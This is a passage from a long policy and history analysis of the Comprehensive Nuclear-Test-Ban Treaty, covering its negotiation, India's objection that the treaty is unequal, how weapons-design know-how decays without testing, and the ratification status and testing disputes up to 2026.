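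India kept the word "explosion" but added "any release of nuclear energy" that resulted from the "assembly or compression of fissile or fusion material" by "chemical explosive or other means", wording it had adapted from an NRDC definition. Read literally, this would have banned subcritical experiments. In such an experiment, each fission causes *k* more on average, those cause *k*² more, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total for each original fission is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Compressing the plutonium raises *k* and so releases a little more nuclear energy, but zero yield permits this because *k* never passes 1 and the reaction dies away.

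The words "fusion material" and "other means" also covered laser fusion. The Acronym Institute prints a version with "rapid" in brackets before "assembly". That word might have exempted ordinary reactors, where fuel releases its energy slowly, but it would hardly have exempted a laser that crushes a pellet in billionths of a second.

None of the three texts defined a nuclear explosion, so the comparison below follows their plain wording and what governments said about it.

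| Activity | Australia's text, as adopted | Indonesia's text | India's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear experiment | Banned, under zero yield | Banned | Banned |
| Subcritical experiment on a weapon | Allowed, on the US reading | Banned | Banned, if read literally |
| Laser fusion | Allowed, on the US reading | Banned if it counted as a weapon test | Apparently banned |
| Computer simulation of a warhead | Allowed | Banned, as Indonesia intended | Allowed |
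| Explosion for civil purposes | Banned | Banned | Disputed |

India's text would have left computer simulation legal, although India complained about simulation for the rest of the negotiations. Of the three proposals, only Indonesia's would have banned it.

(The last entry is odd. Johnson says that India's draft would have permitted civil explosions, which India said it opposed. Its first clause did mention only weapon explosions and other "test" explosions, but a civil device also releases nuclear energy by compressing its fuel, so the added clause would seem to cover it.)

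### Why the wider texts failed

The most respectable objection to banning simulation was the difficulty of verifying a ban. No remote sensor can detect a calculation the way a seismometer detects an explosion. Inspectors would have had to examine the weapons laboratories' computers and understand what was on them, and the five nuclear-weapon states would never have let them in. Many delegations also thought that India's wording would complicate verification without settling which civil activities it allowed.

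Laser fusion was an awkward example for India, which wanted to develop the technology itself. When other governments pointed this out, India made small changes to its draft that did not resolve the problem. The draft also required each state to prevent explosions "beyond its jurisdiction or control", which no government could do. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly ridiculed the proposal. India asked the sceptics to help improve the draft, but no Western delegation replied.

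The nuclear powers had their own objection, that a ban on any nuclear weapon explosion would outlaw using the weapons in war. The Acronym Institute points out that Australia's wording might also do this, so the objection can hardly have been the nuclear powers' main reason for preferring that wording.

It is unclear how much verification decided the outcome, because the text that won was also hard to verify, according to Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked in the White House science office in 1993 and 1994. He said that an underground subcritical test would look "virtually indistinguishable" from a banned hydronuclear one when seen from space. Seismic data could not settle the question either, because they could not show how much of the energy was nuclear and how much came from ordinary explosives. The laboratories could be quite sure that their own experiments stayed subcritical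 (JASON saw "no conceivable scenario" in which the American ones would not), but outsiders would have to take their word for it.

A wider ban might have been easier to enforce on this point. If the treaty had forbidden every underground experiment with high explosives and plutonium, an inspector who found one would not have needed to work out whether *k* had passed 1. But a state could still have moved the work into a building, and India's draft was less simple because it depended on whether energy was released. The difficulty of verification explains why computer simulation stayed legal much better than it explains the same outcome for subcritical experiments, which the United States had already promised to its laboratories.

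Von Hippel's own suggestions were more modest. He wanted independent scientists to review whether the experiments were necessary, and the laboratories to consider conducting them above ground. He also wanted enough openness for other countries to confirm that the experiments were subcritical.

Two other proposals would have limited facilities instead of experiments. Iran suggested closing the test sites and destroying their equipment. Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ukraine endorsed the idea, but nobody drafted a text for it, and the United States refused, saying the sites were also research laboratories. Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for a test. France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Australia opposed this ban, arguing that preparations were hard to define and expensive to monitor.

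Indonesia withdrew its text in February 1996 and accepted Australia's on the understanding that it meant "true zero yield". Iran revived the wider wording that month, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, frustrated by the planned subcritical tests, also took it up for a while. By then Ramaker was chairing the negotiations and working from Australia's sentence.

### An aim or a consequence?

After losing on Article I, the non-aligned states tried to have the preamble state the ban's purpose. Lawyers interpret a treaty's articles in light of its purpose. If the preamble had said the purpose was to stop anyone improving nuclear weapons, a government could later have argued that new warheads or weapons-related laser experiments defeated that purpose, even where no article forbade them.

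In January 1996, India proposed stating that the treaty's "principal objective" was "to end the qualitative improvement and development of nuclear weapon systems". Pakistan proposed similar wording, and several Western delegations liked the idea. Thirteen non-aligned states later suggested a milder version, that a test ban "should end the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States rejected any wording that made ending qualitative improvement an aim of the treaty.

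The thirteen had written about what a ban should achieve, but the adopted preamble says only that ending nuclear explosions will have the effect of "constraining" the improvement of weapons. If a laboratory later improves a warhead without exploding it, critics can call this description too hopeful, but they will find it harder to say that anyone broke a promise. Johnson calls this a "linguistic sleight of hand". Elsewhere the preamble names an objective, but only the general one of contributing to non-proliferation and to "the process of nuclear disarmament".

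According to the Acronym Institute, India's tactics reduced the bargaining power of the states that agreed with it. By late June India was refusing to draft jointly with the other non-aligned states, and said it would negotiate only with the five nuclear powers and only on its own wording. The Western nuclear powers replied that they would not strengthen the preamble unless India promised to sign. India did win agreement that conferences reviewing the treaty should also check whether the aims of the preamble were being realised. The first conference is due ten years after the treaty enters into force.

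### Ghose's case

Arundhati Ghose gave the fullest statement of India's objection on 20 June 1996. She called the draft a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty" rather than a comprehensive ban, and said it was shaped to suit the nuclear powers' technology. China and France had tested during the negotiations, in part to gather data for computer models that would let them refine their weapons "into the distant future". She said India "cannot accept any restraints on its capability" while others refused to give up their weapons.

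India argued that because a ban would stop every state at the level it had reached, it would preserve the gap between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else indefinitely, unless the five also agreed to disarm. India asked for a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years.

Supporters of the treaty answered that the ban did constrain the five, and the history of the talks supports them. The Pentagon would probably not have fought to allow explosions of up to 500 tons, or France up to 300, if computers had already made small explosions unnecessary. Holum's list of weapons that designers could not confidently develop without testing is further evidence. This shows that the five gave something up, but Ghose's complaint was about relative position. A state that had tested once lost more from each further test it had to forgo than a state that had tested hundreds of times.

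Opponents also said that India was using the argument to protect its own option to test, and plenty of evidence supports this. In late 1995 American intelligence saw what looked like preparations for a test at Pokhran, which the Indian government then seems to have called off. According to later reports, Vajpayee authorised tests during his 12 days as prime minister in May 1996, but lost office before anyone could carry them out.

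India's diplomacy fits this suspicion. Its delegation surprised its allies by making the disarmament timetable a condition for the treaty taking effect, though it must have known that the five would refuse. In August Ghose proposed a different condition that apparently left out the timetable. In an earlier round, India had even tried to include itself among the states allowed to conduct civil nuclear explosions.

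India's argument could be self-interested and still be right. The Acronym Institute criticizes India's tactics but grants that its concerns about improving weapons "had validity", whether or not India was sincere. If the Indian government truly believed the ban would keep it in an inferior position, it had good reason to keep its nuclear option open.

Pakistan's support for the treaty is harder for India to explain away, because Pakistan had made nearly the same complaint. In January 1996 its ambassador, Munir Akram, said that some nuclear powers were cutting their arsenals in quantity while "upgrading them qualitatively". Pakistan also joined the thirteen states that wanted a stronger preamble, yet it supported sending the treaty to the General Assembly and voted for it there. Mexico and Indonesia had similar misgivings and also backed the text. They evidently thought that an unequal ban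 was better than continued testing by states that were already ahead. Pakistan's vote committed it to little, however, because it announced at the same time that it would not sign until conditions in its region allowed, which everyone took to mean until India signed.

India's proposed remedy, a timetable for disarmament, was also a poor match for its complaint. It would have removed the warheads, but the five nuclear-weapon states would have kept their designers, computer codes and test data, and could have rebuilt an arsenal faster than anyone else. None of the Indian proposals that Johnson records would have required them to destroy or share that knowledge.

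### Forty-four names

The CTBT has full legal effect only once it enters into force, under the condition set in Article XIV. Negotiators usually require a certain number of ratifications, the formal acts by which states accept a treaty they have signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed three named nuclear powers and any 40 other states, and it took effect more than twenty years before China and France joined.

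Australia and Indonesia suggested that the test ban take effect after 60 ratifications. The United States wanted all five nuclear-weapon states on board and some way to bring the treaty into force if others held back. Britain, Russia and China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan must ratify too. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. According to the British ambassador, Michael Weston, Britain expected that a strict condition would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign, leaving India isolated until it gave in.

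Several states disliked any wording that put these three countries in a class with the five, because it might seem to recognise them as nuclear powers. So the drafters looked for a neutral-sounding rule that would include them. Ramaker's draft of 28 May used the 37 states due to host main stations of the treaty's monitoring network, and India responded by withdrawing its stations. He then used a rule with two conditions. A state had to be taking part in the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, a day after it admitted Israel and 22 others, and had to have nuclear power or research reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This gave 44 states, listed by name in an annex, and all of them have to ratify.

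India called this coercion. Ghose said that India would not accept any wording that affected its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join. She had little legal ground for complaint. Ramaker put on record that Article XIV imposed no obligation on a state outside the treaty, and that the conference it allows after three years to speed up ratification could not impose sanctions. But the political pressure was real, and some of those applying it barely hid it. At a bad-tempered meeting in late June, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony.

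The clause also let India keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone else. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia, warned governments in early June that this was self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign. Ghose made the same point in July, saying that countries insisting on India's inclusion "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". Some diplomats suspected that she was right, and that Britain, Russia and China wanted an excuse to resume testing one day. The Acronym Institute concedes that this may sound like a "far-fetched conspiracy theory". In Johnson's later account, which is easier to believe, tired negotiators had left the question too late and feared losing the whole treaty. On 20 June Ramaker offered a more flexible scheme that could have brought the treaty into force after about five years with 75 ratifications, but Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan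 rejected it.

In August the United States and China reopened the supposedly final text to change the rule for approving inspections. Nobody would reopen it for India, and the Indian press took this as proof that only recognised nuclear powers were listened to. India then blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India. Ghose said that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force as long as it contained Article XIV.

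## Does weapons know-how last when testing ends?

India argued that a test ban would preserve the gap between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. The ban could do that only if the five kept what they had learned from testing. They can store films and measurements for decades, but over that time the people who understand them retire.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented. A state could get them back, but it would have to repeat some of the original inventing. The argument depends on tacit knowledge, which they define, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".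 This knowledge passes between people who work together rather than through documents. If that contact breaks, a later group has to learn it afresh and may need as long as the first group did.

### What designers could not write down

The article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with staff at Los Alamos and Livermore, mostly between 1989 and 1991. By then a modern design code had between 100,000 and a million lines. Designers still said the codes left out "major pieces of physics" and accounted for at best 95 per cent of what happened in an explosion, and sometimes only half. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. One designer had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook.

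Designers made up the difference with judgment, for example about which approximations were safe or whether an ageing part would matter. A physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, which few people ever did. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from eighty around 1976, while another put the figure at about seventy.

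Factories depended on tacit knowledge too. To bond metal layers in the W84, a cruise missile warhead, technicians first had to strip all the oxide from the surface. No instrument could match the human eye at spotting when the metal turned shiny and then slightly hazy. Designers also had to decide whether nicks and scratches on finished parts mattered, and Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests for these decisions a month for each weapon system.

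The designers had a motive to stress the role of judgment, since many of them opposed a test ban and their jobs depended on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that role. The computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to claim that their codes were enough.

### Copying a bomb that already worked

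Some historical evidence does not rely on the designers' word. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists decided that copying it was safer than using their own design, but the copy took them four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people at his design laboratory, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and recalled that his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

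Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they compiled a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them. For example, none knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inwards, shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain took five years to build its bomb. Pakistan later needed several years to master implosion, even though US officials said it was working from a proven Chinese design.

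These timings are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. Each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Some facts also fit their theory poorly. Every known overseas programme seems to have succeeded in its first test. Livermore, which had access to the Los Alamos files, failed with its first two devices in 1953, but it had deliberately tried something new. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than it had.

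Tacit knowledge therefore seems to matter more for the fission stage than for the fusion stage. It matters most for modern primaries, which American designers had made so small and economical that a slight change could stop them from igniting the secondary. A heavier, cruder weapon is less sensitive to such changes. Some of the necessary skill also survives outside weapons laboratories, in the nuclear power industry and among engineers who make armour-piercing charges. A state that lost its designers would lose much of its ability to improve a compact warhead, but less of its ability to build a simple bomb.

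### How tests trained and ranked designers

MacKenzie quotes an interview that the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson conducted with a weapons designer at Livermore. The designer said that of every twenty ideas people proposed, perhaps one was scheduled for a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears when colleagues rejected theirs. Younger designers took their calculations to senior colleagues who had been through tests of their own. If a proposal survived this review, the designer could compare the prediction with measurements from the explosion and learn from the difference. Colleagues also used the result to judge how far to trust the designer.

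Without tests, that last check disappears and senior colleagues' opinion matters much more. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists who turned to simulated testing and tried to train a new generation to maintain devices it could not explode. Even a new epoxy in an old weapon could alarm a design team. He had also found that technical challenges held the Livermore scientists together as "a source of binding energy" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). If the work becomes dull, the laboratories may lose good people well before they retire, which helps explain why one of Clinton's safeguards promised research that would keep them.

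During the US testing moratorium of 1958–61, weapons designers came to rely more on their computer codes, and some senior staff left. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people had started to believe the codes were "absolutely true". After the moratorium, doubts arose about how the codes treated the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used to boost primaries. An underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many deployed weapons.

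Designers now say they understand that problem well, but also that the weapons of that era were more forgiving than later ones. The episode suggests that a laboratory could remain confident even as its judgment declined. At a Los Alamos discussion in 1993, one participant predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially their own designs. If this happened, the laboratory directors' yearly letters might become less reliable while sounding more reassuring.

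### Fogbank

The best-known American case of lost know-how involves Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 submarine warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, then closed the production facilities in the 1990s and dismantled all but a small pilot plant. NNSA needed Fogbank again when it decided to refurbish the warhead in 2000, but by then almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. A 2009 GAO audit found that the agency had kept few records of the process.

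NNSA recognised the danger early and made a sensible plan to build a new plant in time to relearn the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and look for a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because managers disagreed about safety rules. The pilot work stopped in 2003 when the agency moved the money elsewhere, and resumed only in part the following year. NNSA soon dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" were often wrong.

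In March 2007, the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. A crash effort named Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for a substitute, and $24 million to keep the Pantex assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

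Engineers eventually traced the fault to an impurity in one of the raw materials. The old process had depended on it, and modern purification removed it. Los Alamos described the finding in its 2009 article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which cites that article, sums up the lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better records might not have mentioned it, and even rehiring the whole team might not have solved the problem.

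After the recovery, NNSA knew more about Fogbank than the people who first made it. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said the new product was "as good as, if not better than, the original". NNSA was judging its own product, but the claim is plausible because engineers could now control an ingredient that their predecessors had included by accident.

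People used the episode to argue that the United States needed new warheads or new factories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that poor management had done at least as much harm as the loss of trained staff. GAO's account largely supports this, since the plant's delay in opening was almost exactly as long as the warhead's delay. Fogbank shows that a state can lose the ability to make something it once made routinely, but also that a rich state with a competent workforce may be able to recover that ability in a few years.

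While the United States was forgetting how to make Fogbank, it was getting better at working out whether it needed the material. In 2000, Los Alamos could not show with computer models that a substitute would work exactly as Fogbank did, and the Navy preferred the material with a record in nuclear tests. By 2007 the models had improved enough that the laboratory had more confidence in a substitute, and it planned to certify one by the end of 2009.

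### How quickly does experience leave?

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 per cent of the people with test experience leave each year and nobody can replace them. After 30 years, about 21 per cent (0.95³⁰) would remain. By 2026, 34 years after the last American test, about 17 per cent would remain, or eight or nine of an original fifty designers.

Real departures cluster around retirement age, so the loss was probably slower at first and faster later. A designer who joined around 1982 and finished ten years' training just as testing stopped in 1992 would now be about seventy. Someone who joined at 27 in the final year would now be 61 and would have seen few tests, all as a beginner. Nearly everyone who served a full apprenticeship under testing has therefore reached retirement age.

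Whether a skill survives also depends on how many people have it at the start. At the same invented rate, a skill that only one person has is 79 per cent likely to disappear within 30 years. If five people have it and leave independently, the chance of losing it is about 30 per cent, and with twenty people it is under 1 per cent. A large laboratory therefore keeps its rarer skills longer. India and Pakistan had much less testing experience to lose, but they probably also had fewer people who could pass it on, so the loss of experienced people does not automatically help less experienced states catch up.

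Teaching can slow the loss. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) describes a research library whose staff are digitising weapons data and rescuing old nitrate film. A later issue of the laboratory's magazine, devoted to preserving and sharing knowledge, describes changes to how the laboratory teaches staff about weapons (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Digitisation protects the explicit knowledge in the test archive. Courses and joint work can pass on some of the judgment needed to interpret it, especially while a few veterans are still there to explain odd readings.

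*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) gives the closest view of how staff experienced the end of testing. It draws on an anthropologist's six years of observing scientists and engineers at Los Alamos. A senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might not be able to carry out a nuclear test if the government asked for one. "I mean, how do you save a dying culture?" he said. Others joked that they were dinosaurs. But nearly fifteen years into the moratorium, the anthropologist judged the US weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" and more stable than MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected.

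According to the anthropologist, newcomers inherit a community as well as a set of techniques. They learn its habits, its language and its belief that the work matters, which keeps the institution going when its methods change. This helps explain why the laboratories survived, but it is weaker evidence that their judgments are still right. The paper points out that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American deterrent, but an outsider would have had little evidence for a challenge.

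### Knowledge that grows without tests

In 2015 the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, reported that the directors of the weapons laboratories claimed to know more about how nuclear weapons work than they had when they were testing them. This is credible as a claim about physics. Gusterson describes scientists using modern physics to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets, and subcritical experiments and lasers have since added measurements that no test produced.

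Unclassified research helps too. Weapons scientists can present work on fusion power or the interior of Jupiter at ordinary conferences, as Nautilus' *Science Is the New Nuclear Deterrent* describes. Other experts criticise it, and the scientists use what they learn in their secret work. A country with a large scientific community therefore has more help with its weapons than its laboratory staff alone can provide.

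Both the laboratories and the pessimists can be right, because they are often talking about different kinds of knowledge:

| Retained know-how | What tends to happen without tests | What slows the loss or adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment about unfamiliar designs | Decays as veterans leave | Apprenticeship; subcritical experiments |
| Skill in carrying out nuclear tests | Decays | Related underground experiments |
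| Factory craft | Decays when production stops | Continued production |
| Test archive | Lasts, but becomes harder to interpret | Digitisation; notes from veterans |
| Computer codes | Improve | Faster computers, better physics, the test archive |
| Data on materials | Grow | Experiments with X-rays, lasers and plutonium |

A physicist today may understand plutonium better than a designer did in 1985 and still be worse at guessing whether an unusual primary will work. Subcritical experiments help physicists practice this judgment because they predict a result and then find out whether they were right. But the United States rarely conducts these experiments, and none reaches the stage at which boosting begins. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that boosting was especially hard to predict and that laboratories could hardly study it without a nuclear explosion.

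Expanding weapons know-how without testing also costs money. The United States and France pay for their own large machines, and Britain saves money by sharing some of theirs. Russia and China have the archives and laboratories to pursue similar work, though outsiders know much less about the results. India and Pakistan can pay for better computers and some experiments, but they can't buy a larger archive of test data.

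A newcomer needs more than equipment to build a nuclear weapon. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought furnaces suitable for casting uranium, high-speed cameras for studying implosions and computer programs relevant to weapons. International inspectors later found at least five designs but no finished, practical one. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a shortage of skilled people and Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's reactor both held the programme back.

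### Has the gap narrowed or widened?

The ban has probably widened the gap between well-funded, experienced states and those that tested only a few times in their ability to maintain warheads and make modest changes to them. The leading laboratories still have their archives and have spent three decades learning to get more out of them. Newer nuclear states can use the same published physics and ever cheaper computers, which narrows part of the gap. But better computers are more useful to a laboratory that can check their results against hundreds of tests.

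The experienced states' lead in designing unfamiliar weapons and quickly resuming tests has probably narrowed somewhat, because they have lost most of the people who had done either, but they are still far ahead. If everyone began testing again, the United States would have to relearn a good deal, but it would have the archive, better instruments and a large staff.

The first conclusion rests on firmer evidence, including visible facilities, published budgets and the warhead that France fielded after it stopped testing. But most claims about how much the laboratories have learned come from the laboratories. The second conclusion relies mainly on a three-year pause more than sixty years ago, simple arithmetic about retirement, and interviews with people who had reason to value their own experience. Only new test explosions could show how good the surviving judgment is.

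The lead widened because the treaty allowed research to continue and a few governments paid for it. If those governments had closed their laboratories as well as their test sites, it would probably have shrunk within a working lifetime. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss of know-how as something disarming states could pursue on purpose, by dismantling both the weapons and the institutions and skills behind them. The United States has instead trained successors to its weapons scientists and kept them practising on everything short of a nuclear explosion, so the conditions under which MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the weapons to be uninvented have never arisen.

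## Did unequal know-how weaken the test ban?

In 1996 India's ambassador said that her country would never sign the CTBT, and India still has not. By autumn 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but it was not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it had not done so. Nuclear explosions have almost stopped anyway. There were about forty a year on average between 1945 and 1996, and there have been ten in total since, the last in September 2017. Unequal know-how might have hurt the treaty's legal standing, the halt in testing, or both.

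### Thirty years of signatures

Ratifications came quickly at first. Scheinman, in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, counted 51 in October 1999 and 97 by 2003, when 31 of the 44 required states had ratified. Only five more of the 44 have ratified since. Tonga, which is not one of the 44, became the latest party in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

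Of the nine states whose ratification is missing, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified, then withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Scheinman attributes this partly to politics, because conservative Republicans won over moderate colleagues before the Clinton administration had built support. But he thinks objections to the treaty itself mattered more. Opponents doubted that the monitoring network could detect small explosions, that the ban would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that simulation could replace testing. Some said it would take at least a decade to find out whether simulation worked, and that designers would lose their skills in the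 meantime.

These opponents feared that the ban would erode the American lead, the opposite of India's fear that it would freeze that lead in place. They wanted a decade, and more than two have now passed, during which the government has continued to judge that it does not need explosive tests. The Senate still has not voted again, which suggests that party politics now matters more than doubts about simulation.

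Russia withdrew its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The withdrawal has so far changed Russia's legal position more than its conduct. Russia completed the last of its 32 monitoring stations in December 2023, soon after withdrawing, and still sends their data to the treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, in Vienna. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, praised the Russian technicians in his interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

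India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all ten nuclear explosions since the treaty opened for signature. No signatory is confirmed to have tested since then. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. In a September 2016 joint statement published by the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear-weapon states declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the purpose of the test ban. Lawyers could argue about whether this obligation still binds the United States, which said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification.

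### The testing dispute of 2025–26

On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department conducts nuclear tests, and that some people thought the order was about missiles. The energy secretary soon said the new tests would not include nuclear explosions, according to a New York Times report cited in NIPP's *Proceedings December 2025* (2025). Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, AP reported.

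In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the shock in a large cavity and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 did not mention such a test, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes. DiNanno suggested that the Chinese test had prompted Trump's order, according to the broadcaster KRDO. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

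The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from China's Lop Nur test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando, head of seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the pattern of waves fitted an explosion, but that a single station had recorded a weak signal and the event could have been natural.

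*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) said on 6 February that the organisation's network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said that the data alone could not show what had caused them. The statements are compatible because the network is built to identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller. But someone who had read only the first statement might have wrongly thought that the CTBTO had cleared China.

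A muffled explosion could produce such a small signal. Liang cites the National Academies' estimate that a cavity in hard rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. China has tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur, so DiNanno's account is physically possible. However, a state could not be sure in advance how well its cavity would muffle the explosion. As of mid-February, no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

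The US accusation against Russia is older and no easier to check. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. When pressed, he said only that Russia had the capability to conduct very small tests, according to Stanford FSI's *Don't Resume Nuclear Testing*. A US statement in June repeated the original assessment, and DiNanno made the accusation again in 2026, but Russia denies it.

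Yeaw said that testing on an equal basis would not mean a return to huge atmospheric blasts. The standard to match was what he said China and Russia were doing, which implies small underground explosions. He gave no date and left the decision to Trump, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026).

Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that by September 2026 the administration had taken no active steps that year towards explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The United States was also working to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, and on 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives underground for that purpose, The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported. A senior NNSA official later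 said the team had dug a very large cavity 1,000 feet down to imitate a hidden test, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

### Does a lack of test data explain the hold-outs?

The states with the least test data have mostly ratified the treaty, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if unequal know-how had kept states out. Of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force, 35 have done so. France and Britain are the only two of those 35 that have tested, and the other 33 have no test data. The United States and Russia, which have the world's largest archives of test data, are both among the nine states whose ratification is missing.

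Most of those 33 do not want nuclear weapons, however, so their lack of data puts them at little disadvantage. The complaint better fits the states that built weapons outside the group of five. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel had conducted few or no nuclear tests by 1996, and none of them has ratified the treaty. But each also has a hostile neighbour or a long-standing enemy, so this pattern doesn't show whether inequality or fear kept them from ratifying. Each state's statements and actions are better evidence.

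| State | Position | Relevant words or actions | Explanation they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Senate debate of 1999 | Domestic politics; doubts about verification and simulation |
| Russia | Ratified, then withdrew | Sought the same legal status as the United States | Rivalry and prestige |
| China | Signed | Urges the five to renew their moratorium, but has not ratified | Probably rivalry with the United States |
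| India | Not signed | Called the treaty unequal in 1996; named China and Pakistan as threats in 1998 | Inequality and regional security |
| Pakistan | Not signed | Voted for the treaty, but would not sign until regional conditions allowed | Regional security |
| North Korea | Not signed | Tested six times from 2006 to 2017 | Probably security and prestige |
| Israel | Signed | Co-sponsored a UN resolution in 2016 urging hold-outs to ratify | Probably regional security |
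| Egypt | Signed | Criticised American subcritical tests in 1995 | Probably regional security, with some resentment of inequality |
| Iran | Signed | Tried to widen the ban in 1996 | Probably regional security, with some resentment of inequality |

India has the best claim that unequal know-how kept it out of the treaty. But it justified its 1998 tests by pointing to China and Pakistan, and its officials later said it could build large thermonuclear weapons without another test. If a lack of test data had been the main obstacle, India could have signed once it believed it had enough.

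India's complaint about an "unequal Treaty" was also about its rank below the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which a better archive of test data would not change. India's record therefore suggests that its motives were mixed, and that know-how mattered but was probably not decisive after 1998.

Pakistan shared India's complaint but still voted for the text, which is good evidence that it could tolerate the inequality and was more concerned about the danger from India. Israel supported the 2016 resolution, which included a call for Israel to ratify, and this suggests that it has no basic objection to a ban.

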